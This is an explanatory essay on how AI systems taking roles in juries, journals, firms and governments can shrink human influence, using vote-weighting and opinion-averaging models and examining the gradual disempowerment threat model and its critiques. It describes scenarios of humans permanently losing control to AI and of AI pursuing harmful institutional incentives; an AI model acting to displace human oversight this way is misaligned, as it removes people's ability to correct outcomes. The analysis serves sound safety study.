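# How AI systems replace people in collective intelligence, and what happens to human influence

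## Collective intelligence, human roles and how influence is measured

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, judge or decide, which arises from how the group combines its members' contributions. Juries, forecasting contests, scientific journals and encyclopedias that anyone may edit all rely on it. Until recently, every member of such a group was a person. AI systems now write, review, forecast and mediate alongside people, and a group that includes both is a hybrid collective.

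When AI systems take over work in these groups, human influence may or may not shrink. Human influence means how much the collective's outcome would change if the people in it judged or wanted something different. People can keep this influence after giving up a task. Someone who hires a driver, for example, still chooses the destination. They can also lose it while keeping the task, the title and the right of veto, if the outcome stops depending on them. Some researchers argue that many small replacements could add up to a permanent loss of human influence over society, a hypothesis they call gradual disempowerment. Whether a particular replacement contributes to such a loss depends on which roles passed to AI and how much the remaining people can still change the outcome.

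Researchers define collective intelligence differently. In *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Cui and Yasseri (2024) use the term for groups whose members interact and "wisdom of crowds" for the statistical pooling of independent judgments, though they concede that the literature often mixes the two. They also describe research on a "c-factor", a score that predicts how well a group does across many kinds of task. The score rises with members' sensitivity to one another and with evenly shared conversation, but does not correlate strongly with the average or highest intelligence in the group. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, place hybrid groups on a range between all-human and all-AI groups. The broad definition above covers all of these cases, including the simplest, in which people never interact and someone else combines their judgments.

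### Why pooling judgments works

In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards, discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) reported a median estimate of 1,207 pounds and a true weight of 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and corrected both figures. The median was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197, an error of about 1%. The mean of all the entries was also 1,197 pounds.

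Individual competitors did far worse. One guessed the weight correctly, but a quarter of the entries were 1,162 pounds or less and a quarter were 1,236 or more, so about half the competitors missed by at least 35 pounds.

Each guess is the true weight plus an error, so the average guess is the true weight plus the average error. Errors above and below the truth cancel, and how fully they cancel depends on how independent they are. Wallis reports a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 62 pounds. If 787 errors of that size are independent and have no overall bias, the typical error of their mean is 62 divided by the square root of 787, or 2.2 pounds. If the errors of any two competitors instead have a correlation of 0.1, as might happen if many of them had read the same tip, the typical error of the mean rises to about 20 pounds. A million more competitors would hardly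 reduce it, because averaging does not cancel the part of the error that competitors share.

A crowd's accuracy also depends on its members' competence. Galton compared the average competitor to the average voter, but Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that the great majority of competitors were probably butchers, farmers or others who handled cattle for a living. Pooling judgments removes scattered error but cannot supply knowledge that nobody in the crowd has, and if a crowd leans the wrong way, its pooled answer becomes more reliably wrong as the crowd grows.

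Groups can undermine these conditions themselves. Hemmatian and colleagues review experiments in which people who could see each other's estimates converged on a narrower range, made larger collective errors and became more confident. Variety helps up to a point, after which it creates more friction than new solutions. Loosely connected groups tend to do better on hard problems, where the first good answer is seldom the best, because they keep exploring several approaches. An AI system that gives every member the same advice can reduce this variety, even if the advice is good. Researchers call this loss of variety homogenisation.

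Somebody also has to choose the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many contributions into one result. Galton preferred the median on democratic grounds, because a majority would reject any other estimate as too low or too high. The choice affects both accuracy, since the median and mean differed by 11 pounds, and who has influence. A competitor who raises a guess by 787 pounds raises the mean by one pound, but a competitor whose guess is already above the median can't change the median by raising it.

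### Five roles, and what it means to hold one

Most collectives do more than calculate averages, and their members do different jobs. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divide decisions into four stages: initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing among them), implementation, and monitoring. They argue that organisations whose managers do not bear the financial consequences of their decisions survive by having some people initiate and implement decisions and others ratify and monitor them.

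Their list needs two more roles for groups that include AI, which brings the total to five. The first is choosing which proposals get looked at, which becomes a separate role when there are thousands of them. The second is setting goals, which has to be added because Fama and Jensen assume that a firm serves those who hold the claim on its profits.

| Role | In a scientific journal | Nearest stage in Fama and Jensen |
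|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Authors submit papers | Initiation |
| Selecting what gets attention | An editor decides which papers go to referees | None |
| Judging | Referees assess the papers and the editor accepts or rejects | Ratification and monitoring |
| Carrying out | Staff edit and publish accepted papers | Implementation |
| Setting goals and rules | The society that owns the journal fixes its scope and standards | None |

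An AI system can hold any of these roles alone or share it with people. If one system both proposes and judges, the separation that Fama and Jensen thought essential disappears, even if the organisation chart still shows separate roles.

Holding a role is a poor guide to influence. A warehouse worker who fetches the items on a computer's list has almost no say in what ships. A taxi passenger does none of the driving, but the car's destination depends on where the passenger wants to go. This is why the definition of human influence includes what people want as well as what they judge. People whose judgments no longer matter could in principle keep a great deal of influence if the AI system's behaviour varies with what they want. Anyone who can no longer judge the system's output would find it hard to check whether its behaviour varies in this way.

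In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to make or veto a decision, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects whose values neither knows at the start. The superior learns the values with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and both probabilities depend on effort. A superior who knows the values picks the project she prefers. One who does not know them approves whatever the subordinate suggests, because a blind choice could turn out worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority when only he knows the values, which happens in a share (1 − E) × e of cases.

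Suppose the superior is a person and the subordinate is an AI system. The person has time to understand one case in ten, and the system finds a workable proposal in 95% of cases. The system's proposal then prevails 85.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.95) and the person's own choice 10% of the time. In the remaining 4.5%, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead. The person could have reversed every one of these decisions, but approving a proposal is sensible when she doesn't understand the case, as long as the system's aims overlap enough with her own. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the causes of a downward shift in real authority. Doubling the number of AI agents one person supervises would cause such a shift without changing anyone's formal rights.

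Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that machine outputs can also acquire authority through delegation and organisational rules, even though the machine has no human understanding of its role. Suppose a hospital asks doctors for a written reason whenever they depart from a program's recommendation, but not when they follow it. Every doctor keeps the right to decide, but disagreeing with the program now takes extra time.

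### Optimal weights

Votes allow a more exact treatment. Take a yes-or-no question with one correct answer, where both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each member votes independently and is right with a known probability p. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, worked out which rule gives such a group the best chance of being right. It is a weighted vote in which each member's weight is

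w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

the natural logarithm of the odds that the member is right.

The formula follows from ordinary probability. When a person who is right 60% of the time votes yes, that vote is 1.5 times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no (0.6 against 0.4), so it multiplies the odds on yes by 1.5. Independent votes multiply the odds one after another, and logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, so the group should count that vote for the other side. As *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes, each weight depends only on that voter's competence.

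Consider nine people who are each right 60% of the time. Each has a weight of 0.405, for a total of 3.65. By simple majority vote, they reach the right answer 73% of the time. Now an AI that is right 90% of the time joins them, with a weight of 2.20. If seven people oppose the AI and two agree with it, the seven lose by 2.84 to 3.01. At least eight of the nine must oppose the AI to overrule it.

The table shows the calculation for the same group with AIs of different accuracy. The fourth column gives the share of all decisions in which the nine people overturn the AI's answer.

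| AI's accuracy | AI's weight | People who must oppose it | Decisions the people change | Group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 6 of 9 | 21% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 7 of 9 | 6.6% | 82.6% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 8 of 9 | 1.0% | 90.4% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 9 of 9 | 0.08% | 95.0% |
| 98% | 3.89 | Impossible | 0 | 98.0% |

Once the AI's accuracy exceeds about 97.5%, it outweighs all nine people together, and no human vote changes the result. Human influence has nearly gone well before that point. With an AI that is 90% accurate, the people overturn one decision in a hundred, and they are right about two times in three when they do. This happens because the voting rule produces the most accurate answer available, not because of a power grab or a badly designed vote. A group that wanted to leave its human members more say, for instance through a veto, might have to accept some loss of accuracy.

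Weight and influence are also different quantities. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) analyzes two voters who are both better than chance, one more accurate than the other. The optimal rule always follows the more accurate voter, so the weaker voter never changes a result despite having a positive weight. A person paired with a more accurate AI is in the weaker voter's position if the person contributes only a yes or a no.

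A second AI can give people back some influence. Suppose two 90% AIs make independent errors and join the same nine people. When the AIs agree, their joint weight of 4.39 exceeds the people's 3.65. When they disagree, in 18% of cases, their weights cancel and the majority of the nine people decides. With only one AI, the people changed one decision in a hundred. Adding the second also raises the group's accuracy to about 94%. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) gives an example with two stronger and three weaker voters in which giving the weaker voters some weight works better than following the best member alone, because the weaker voters break ties between the stronger ones.

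All of this depends on the AIs' errors being independent. If the group adds three copies of the same 90% AI and counts them as independent voters, their combined weight is 6.59, far more than that of the nine people. But the copies always vote alike, so the second and third add no information. The group's accuracy slips from 90.4% to 90.0%, and the share of decisions that the people change drops from 1% to zero. Anyone who monitored only accuracy would probably miss this loss of influence. Two AI systems from different companies that learned from much the same text presumably fall somewhere between perfect copies and independent voters, and the right weight for the pair depends on how often they make the same errors.

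When voters are copies of one another, a vote can always match the result without influencing it. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* distinguishes a voter's influence (the chance that changing this one vote would change the result) from a voter's effect (how closely the result matches the vote). If three or more voters always vote the same way under majority rule, each has an effect of one and an influence of zero. Similarly, a human reviewer whose verdict always matches the final outcome might control that outcome or might only be following along. Agreement rates therefore cannot show that people are in charge without evidence of what happens when they disagree.

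The theorem assumes that everybody's accuracy is known, but in practice someone has to estimate it from past performance. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) shows that, under the standard approach that treats each voter's accuracy as a fixed unknown, no single rule based on such estimates is best in every case. Errors in the estimates change how much influence each voter has. If an AI scores 98% on a test set but only 90% on the cases the group actually faces, weights based on the test score leave all nine people with no influence on the result.

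### Repeated averaging

Members of real groups talk and change their minds before they vote. The statistician Morris DeGroot published the standard model of this process in 1974. Each member starts with an estimate and, in each round, replaces it with a weighted average of the estimates they can see, including their own. The weights represent trust and stay fixed. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain that if every member pays attention to every other, directly or through other members, and the estimates do not cycle forever, then they converge on one value. That consensus is a weighted average of the starting estimates, and the weight on each member's starting estimate is a natural measure of that member's influence.

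In a simple example, the people in a group are one party and an AI is the other. In each round, the people's new estimate is the average of their own last estimate and the AI's. The AI's new estimate is nine tenths its own last estimate and one tenth the people's. The people start by giving some event a 30% chance, and the AI starts at 90%.

| Round | People's estimate | AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
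| Start | 30 | 90 |
| 1 | 60 | 84 |
| 2 | 72 | 81.6 |
| 3 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| Final consensus | 80 | 80 |

The final value of 80 is one sixth of 30 plus five sixths of 90, so the people ended up with one sixth of the influence, even though they gave the AI only half their trust in any round.

If people put a share a of their weight on the AI in each round and the AI puts a share b on the people, the people's starting view ends with a weight of b / (a + b), here 0.1 / 0.6. How far the AI's estimate moves in response to people therefore matters as much as how far people defer to it. When b is zero, the people's starting view disappears for any a above zero. A public that gave an unresponsive AI 1% of its trust in each round would still end at the AI's view, but it would take longer.

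That calculation did not use accuracy, which is its main difference from optimal weights. An AI can dominate a DeGroot consensus because people trust it, whether or not it deserves the trust. Golub and Jackson show that a growing society converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks toward zero. A society in which an AI holds five sixths of the influence at every population size does not meet this condition. If the AI's initial estimate is off by 12 points, it pulls the consensus off by 10, however many people take part. How quickly the society reaches agreement is unrelated to whether it gets the answer right.

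The AI in the two-party example starts with a view of its own. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that doesn't. It learns from what people currently believe and gives them a summary, which they combine with what they hear from one another. The consensus is still an average of what people originally knew, so in a sense people keep all the influence, but the AI changes which people have it. If the training data over-represent a majority group whose members already listen mostly to each other, that group's errors count twice.

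In their model, the AI's effect on learning depends heavily on how fast it updates. When it updates too quickly, it learns from beliefs it has just shaped, and no range of training weights reliably improves learning across the possible social networks. Slower updating makes such improvement possible. Local systems, each of which learns from one community or on one topic, improve learning in every environment the model allows, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. These results are theorems about a simplified world and are not based on measurements. But they show that measuring influence only as a split between people and AI can be too coarse, because an AI may also shift influence from some people to others.

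Recent experiments with groups of language models suggest that DeGroot's rule only loosely describes how AI systems revise their views. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports 315 runs in which the models were told to give their own opinion either 80% or 60% of the weight. The groups reached agreement, but on values other than those DeGroot's rule predicts. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured the updating directly in 73,080 exchanges with eight models. Some moved to positions outside the range of every opinion they had seen. Some moved away from the other party's view, which amounts to giving it a negative weight, and DeGroot's rule does not allow negative weights. Many also drifted steadily in one direction whatever they heard. In simulations of 10,000 agents built from these measurements, four of the eight models ended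 in confident agreement on false claims.

Drift weakens anyone's influence on the outcome. If each round raises the average belief by two points, a group that starts at 20% reaches certainty after 40 rounds and one that starts at 60% reaches it after 20, so the starting view affects only the timing. The eight models are small, with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the simulated groups contained no people, so the result is weak evidence about a panel of citizens working with a leading system. It does make it unsafe to infer influence from a diagram of who listens to whom. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) tries to repair DeGroot's equation by adding one term for drift and another for the tendency to give like-minded agents more weight. People also depart from the simple rule, and Golub and Jackson themselves describe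 the fixed weights as rigid and the model as a first approximation.

### What the measures leave out

Both measures apply only after the most important choices have been made. Nitzan and Paroush assume a group whose members have identical objectives but different abilities. A related paper, *Small Panels of Experts in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, specifies that the experts share a system of norms and that the "correct" choice is the one that best suits their common purpose. Without a common purpose there is no correct choice, so p is undefined and the formula can't be used.

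Nitzan and Paroush give the example of a firm managed by its heads of production, marketing and personnel. Suppose the three must decide whether to close a plant, and an AI predicts the effect on profit far better than any of them. If "correct" means "more profitable", the optimal weights give the AI the decision. But if the head of personnel thinks the extra profit would not justify the job losses, the disagreement is about the goal, and records of past accuracy cannot settle it. Applying the formula anyway assumes, without argument, that profit should decide the matter.

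DeGroot's model has the same gap. It describes how estimates of a quantity converge but doesn't cover who chose the quantity. At Plymouth, the organisers set the fee, offered the prizes and decided that the crowd would estimate the dressed weight, though they may not have entered any guesses themselves.

Choosing the options can matter as much as voting on them. If an AI picks two plans out of fifty and nine people hold every vote between those two, the people have less influence than their share of the votes implies. An AI's 97.5% accuracy means that 97.5% of its answers match ones somebody has accepted as correct. The AI's voting weight depends on that accuracy, so whoever supplies the accepted answers also determines how many human votes it takes to overrule the AI.

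## The argument that losing roles leads to losing control

When an editorial board or a forecasting team gives an AI too much weight, people outside the group can usually correct the mistake. Owners can change the rules, customers can leave and legislators can ban the practice. Gradual disempowerment would remove these corrections too, because AI would have replaced people in so many institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this process with the more familiar scenario of a sudden AI takeover. In its account, people hand over one role after another, often for sensible reasons, and no AI system has to seek power or deceive anyone.

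Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar decline in the 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. Christiano argued that machine learning makes it easier to pursue what people can measure, such as reported crime, than what they actually want, such as safety, and that people could slowly lose the ability to correct the difference. Kulveit and colleagues put more emphasis on participation, and their argument has six premises:

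1. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people to take part.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of the roles that institutions depend on.
3. Competition punishes organisations and countries that keep people in those roles.
4. Votes, purchases and ownership cannot make up for the lost participation.
5. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.
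6. The result becomes irreversible.

Kulveit and colleagues divide the argument slightly differently, into six core claims. The first two, which cover premise 1, are that large social systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and that they stay that way both through deliberate acts such as voting and through their reliance on human work and thought. The third claim, that less reliance on people weakens both kinds of influence, corresponds to premise 4. The fifth and sixth correspond to premises 5 and 6. They defend premises 2 and 3 elsewhere in the paper, but not in the list of claims, which covers only what would follow if institutions came to rely less on people.

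Their fourth claim, which matches none of the premises above, is that AI will be more effective than people at pursuing the harmful results that institutions already reward. If a social media company earns more when its users can't stop scrolling, an AI that designs the feed may be better at keeping them scrolling than a team of human designers, some of whom might object. This would speed up the loss of influence, but the argument does not depend on it.

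### Why institutions have served people

A company that depends on workers has to pay them, and one that depends on customers has to make something they want. A government that relies on income tax does better when its citizens are healthy, educated and employed. It also needs clerks, police officers and soldiers, any of whom can refuse an order or carry it out slowly. Culture has depended on people too. Sahoo (2026) points out in *Memetic Capture* that practices tend to disappear when they undermine the communities that sustain them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people overlook the protection this dependence gives them because they have never seen a society without it.

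States that live on oil revenue partly show what happens when a government needs its people less. Oil extraction takes few workers, and the money reaches the treasury without passing through citizens' wages. The government therefore has less reason to bargain with taxpayers, and it can spend the revenue on subsidies, public-sector jobs and a loyal security service. Political scientists call such countries rentier states, and Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples. Many Saudi and Omani citizens live comfortably, but they cannot vote their rulers out. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that taxes AI profits instead of wages to have similarly little reason to give its citizens representation. AI could reduce a government's need for its people further than oil has, because an oil state still needs people in its ministries and army.

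A government's need for its people cannot be the whole explanation, though. Norway struck oil in the North Sea in 1969 and remained a democracy. By then it had had universal suffrage since 1913, along with well-established parties, courts and unions. Rich countries also spend heavily on retired people, whose work they no longer need. A defender of the premise can reply that retired people vote, that workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw them, and that Norway kept taxing wages after the oil arrived. Even so, Norway's experience suggests that institutions built while a government needed its people can survive when it needs them less. A country is probably better off deciding how to share AI's proceeds while its workers still have bargaining power.

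### Cheaper substitutes and the pressure to use them

Earlier machines replaced people in particular tasks, and people eventually moved to others, though this could take decades. During Engel's Pause, which Irwin and colleagues date from 1790 to 1830, output per person grew rapidly while real wages stagnated. Workers later found jobs in the mechanised factories. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people replaced by AI will be able to move to other work in the same way, because they expect AI to compete with people in almost every function, including decision-making, art and companionship. If AI also learns new jobs faster than people can train for them, new jobs will not make institutions depend on people again.

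An economist might object that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, because even if AI is better at every task, it makes sense to use it where its lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. This holds as long as AI capacity is scarce, but it does not guarantee a living wage. If an AI can draft a contract for ten cents, few clients will pay a person much more for an equally good draft, and someone who works at that price has little bargaining power. The objection is more convincing for work that people want a human to do, such as sitting on a jury, and for tasks that people and AI do better together than either does alone.

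Cheap substitutes matter more because not everyone is free to decline them. Suppose ten firms sell the same service for $100, of which $30 pays for people to check the work. One firm has an AI do the checking for $2 and cuts its price to $75. Customers who can't see any difference in quality move to that firm, and the other nine must follow or shrink. All ten owners might have preferred that every firm keep using people. Governments that worry about a rival's economy or army face similar pressure.

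Regulation can relieve this pressure by imposing the same rule on every competitor, as laws against child labour did. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a percentage surcharge on the price of using AI models, which companies bill by small units of text called tokens. Cloud-computing companies would verify the amounts charged, and the revenue would go to the country where people use the AI. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such laws while they still have an incentive to.

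A token tax would do more to protect public revenue than to protect human roles. In the example of the ten firms, a 10% tax raises the cost of AI checking from $2 to $2.20, while people cost $30. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt services that one business sells to another, so the checking might not be taxed at all. A government that came to rely on the tax would start to resemble an oil state. A law that required a qualified person to check each case would protect the role directly, but it would cost firms far more, and they would lobby harder against it. Foreign competitors might also ignore it. Regulation can therefore reduce competitive pressure, but only if it covers the relevant competitors and protects the role itself.

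### Votes, purchases and ownership

People who lost their jobs to AI would still have the legal right to vote, spend money and own shares in the companies that run the AI. If those rights were enough to keep humans in control, people might live comfortably while AI worked for them.

Spending gives people influence in proportion to their share of the economy. Suppose people buy all of an economy's output, worth 100 units. Over several decades their spending doubles to 200 while total output grows to 2,000, most of it chips, power stations and other goods that AI-run companies buy from one another. People are twice as rich, but their purchases now steer a tenth of production instead of all of it. Kulveit and colleagues also consider a worse outcome, in which people can no longer obtain enough resources to support themselves.

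Owners of AI-run companies are entitled to direct what those companies buy, so ownership could in principle close this gap. However, Kulveit and colleagues draw on the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital will not prevent disempowerment. Owners who can't evaluate their managers' proposals would keep formal authority but lose real authority, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. Many people own no shares, and those who do might be entitled to dismiss an AI manager but would need another AI's advice on whether to do so and which system should take over.

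Election results take effect because officials carry them out, and because a government that ignores them risks strikes, mutinies and riots. These threats weaken if AI systems run and guard government offices. But AI officials that refused unlawful orders could protect elections more reliably than some human officials have. The claim that formal rights can't replace participation is therefore considerably weaker if AI systems follow the law than if they do whatever their operators tell them.

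### What faithful assistants could change

Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient to keep people in control. If developers learn to make AI systems that do exactly what their users want, everyone could have a capable adviser that reads the small print, follows the city council's plans and argues its user's case. Kulveit and colleagues include such delegates among their proposed remedies, but do not consider alignment of this kind enough. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also warns that people could lose power even if AI systems never seek it.

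In the example of the ten firms, a faithful assistant to any one owner would recommend replacing the checkers, because that is the owner's best move given what competitors will do. All ten assistants could serve their users perfectly and still produce an industry that none of the owners wanted.

Good assistants might also help all ten owners escape the trap by explaining it to them, negotiating an agreement to keep human checkers, and monitoring whether everyone honours it. This possibility deserves more weight than the word "insufficient" suggests, since the owners' failure to coordinate drives the competitive pressure. The agreement would work only if it bound newcomers and foreign firms, and if those who gain from replacement did not have much better assistants than everyone else. The checkers would also need a place in the negotiation, because the owners could just as easily agree to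 dismiss them.

### How losses could spread

Companies that profit from replacing people can spend part of the profit on lobbying and advertising. More favorable laws and attitudes then let them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues use this loop to explain why people might fail to stop the process even if they noticed it. People would need support from the state and the public to defend their place in the economy, and the same companies would be working to influence both.

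Sahoo considers culture the most dangerous starting point. People notice when they lose a job or when their votes stop mattering. But if AI changes a culture, it also changes the standards by which people judge the result, so they may feel no loss. AI systems can displace the people who make stories and music, the curators who choose what reaches an audience, and the friends, mentors and opponents with whom people work out what they value. Since people could be content or discontented if Sahoo is right, testing the argument requires evidence that does not rely on how they feel.

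Reinforcement also does not always end in total loss. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and this leads to further rounds of political and cultural losses. If each round is half the size of the one before, people lose another 5 points, then 2.5, and the total approaches 20. If each round is nine tenths of the one before, the total approaches 100. If each is at least as large as the one before, the losses continue until no influence remains. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect knock-on losses, but they do not show that the ratio between rounds is high enough for a complete loss. Strikes, new laws and other forms of resistance lower that ratio.

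### Would society stand by?

The most detailed critique of the argument so far is about resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios treat technology as the main actor and the public as onlookers, and that they include feedback that makes the loss worse but none that slows it. He criticizes both Kulveit and colleagues' argument and a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses.

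Jedlička observes that people respond to what they believe is happening. A solvent bank can fail because its customers expect it to. Similarly, if the public blames AI for a wave of layoffs, the political effect may be the same even if bad management caused them. Such beliefs matter most when organised groups act on them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Jedlička also expects conflict with an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology.

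Institutions could also send different countries down different paths. In Britain, the Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway track, and the choice proved hard to undo. Jedlička thinks early decisions about AI, such as whether companies release their models for anyone to download, may have equally lasting effects. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger social protection than the United States, while the Chinese state keeps tight control over how companies deploy AI. These differences make it less likely that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear.

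Personal relationships with AI could lead people to support AI systems or to resist them. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for security while their mothers were away. People who grow up with such attachments might defend AI systems politically. Others might feel that the systems limit their freedom and rebel, a response psychologists call reactance.

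Jedlička builds the idea of a "social singularity" from these mechanisms. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI development accelerates beyond human control. A social singularity would occur if people's expectation of that point provoked a reaction strong enough to redirect how companies and governments develop or use AI. It could come before the technological singularity and could prevent it. On this view, widespread belief in a forecast of disempowerment might help prevent that disempowerment.

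Jedlička identifies a real gap in the original argument but overstates how passive it assumes the public to be. Kulveit and colleagues consider attempts to protect human economic power through the state and cultural attitudes. They expect such attempts to fail under economic pressure, but Jedlička is right that they do not establish this.

Jedlička's historical examples are only partly reassuring. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The 2023 writers' strike put pressure on the studios because they needed writers. A strike does little harm to an employer who no longer needs the strikers, so this kind of resistance weakens as AI replaces more people. Jedlička's case is therefore strongest for the years before AI can fill most roles.

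Some of the mechanisms also favour disempowerment. Early choices that are hard to undo may be bad ones, and emotional attachment may lead people to defend AI systems. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. The critique makes a smooth, worldwide loss of human control look less likely, but a violent or uneven process could also end with people losing control.

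### When a loss becomes permanent

Delegation seems harmless as long as people can take the role back, as someone who hires a driver can.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) uses permanent disempowerment as its test of catastrophe. It defines this as humanity losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and permanently losing every realistic means of restoring that influence. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control, however serious, meets this definition. A large and prosperous human population could still be permanently disempowered.

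People can keep the right to take a role back from AI after losing the ability to do so, which is why the word "realistic" matters. For example, an insurer might use AI to settle 100,000 claims a day and keep only 50 claims handlers, who can each settle 20 a day. Its directors could switch the AI off at any time, but 99% of claims would then go unsettled. After a few years without recruitment, the company might also have nobody who could train new handlers. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore judge control by what people can do in practice. Reviewers need usable evidence, enough time, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. An organisation needs a substitute that keeps essential services running and would not fail along with the AI.

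They also separate gradual loss from sudden disaster. In simplified notation, they put the total probability of an existential outcome at

p(1 − Q) + g,

where p is the probability of an AI-related catastrophe, Q is the chance of avoiding permanent loss if one happens, and g is the probability of permanent loss without any catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment belongs to g. A government could halve p or double Q and leave g exactly where it was.

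Optimists can point to aviation, medicine and nuclear power, where regulators and professions learned to manage new dangers. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that institutions can adapt to AI too. They add that institutions may improve and still fall behind AI, and that keeping pace is not enough if safeguards were inadequate at the start.

Their definition also makes permanence hard to prove. A society that has failed to regain influence after thirty years might do so after forty, so a long loss is not evidence of a permanent one. Anyone who claims permanence has to explain why the realistic ways of regaining influence would remain unavailable. Kulveit and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They argue that even the worst regimes of the past relied on people, so people kept some influence and the regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. A state and an economy that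 AI could run alone would not have that limit. The explanation is plausible, but it requires AI to replace people almost completely, including in maintenance and security. Irreversibility is the least well supported of the six premises, and the claim of an existential catastrophe depends on it.

### What the argument predicts for a single collective

The argument cannot be tested on a whole civilisation, but most of its premises imply predictions about a single newsroom, hospital or online community. The argument loses much of its support if those predictions fail where AI has advanced furthest. Even if they come true, they do not establish the larger conclusion, because people may be able to leave one collective for another or change the law that governs it.

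Sahoo proposes an index of human influence over culture that could supply some of the measurements. It combines the human share of production, the human share of decisions about what gets distributed, how much people deal with other people, and the diversity of what AI produces. Within a single collective, researchers could track the first three separately, because a combined score might hide a collapse in one of them. Sahoo also proposes that regulators intervene when any single component falls too fast. These measures cover only who holds each role, so researchers would also have to check whether outcomes change when people disagree with the AI or want something different.

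| Premise | What it predicts in one collective | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | As AI takes over members' work, the organisers respond less to members' complaints and threats to leave | Members keep their say over rules and goals after their work is no longer needed |
| AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute | AI matches people's results on real cases at lower cost, and adding people to the AI stops improving them | People and AI together keep doing better than AI alone |
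| Competition punishes those who keep people in | Collectives that keep people in their roles lose users, money or contributors to those that do not | They hold their position, either because users value human involvement or because a rule binds all competitors |
| Formal rights cannot replace participation | People keep their votes or vetoes, but outcomes stop changing when they object | Objections still change outcomes, including on questions of purpose |
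| Losses reinforce one another | After AI takes one role, others follow: people who cannot read all the AI's proposals let AI choose among them, and then judge them | AI fills one role for years while people keep the others |
| The loss becomes irreversible | When the collective tries to work without AI, it finds that the people, skills or records it needs have gone | It returns a role to people within a reasonable time and at a bearable cost |

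## Experiments in which people and AI agents decide together

When a newsroom or hospital adopts AI, nobody can observe what the organization would have done without it. In laboratory experiments, researchers can compare groups with and without AI. They give the same task to groups of people, groups of AI agents and mixed groups, or they move an AI member to a different position and see whether the result changes. Most of these experiments last minutes or hours, so they can show how AI members change a group's decisions but not whether a loss of influence becomes permanent.

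### A few simple bots

The best-known experiment predates modern chatbots. Shirado and Christakis (2017, *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*) recruited 4,000 people for an online colouring game. Each game had 20 positions in a network, and every player had to choose a colour that no linked neighbour was using. In some games, simple programs (bots) filled three of the positions. Sessions lasted up to half an hour, with a bonus of up to $3 that shrank the longer the group took (supplementary information).

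A network can get stuck when every player has made the best choice given the neighbours' colours. To remove the last clash, a player then has to create a new one temporarily, which looks like a mistake to that player. The bots usually made the locally best choice too, but some picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. Shirado and Christakis found that slightly random bots in central positions cut the median solution time by 55.6%, with the clearest benefit on hard problems. People also began to play differently with one another, which spread the benefit beyond the bots' neighbours.

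These bots made up 15% of the group and knew nothing about the solution. Their effect came from their position in the group and how they behaved, so a small share of members with no special competence can greatly change a group's result. The people lost nothing they wanted, because the experimenters had given everyone the same goal.

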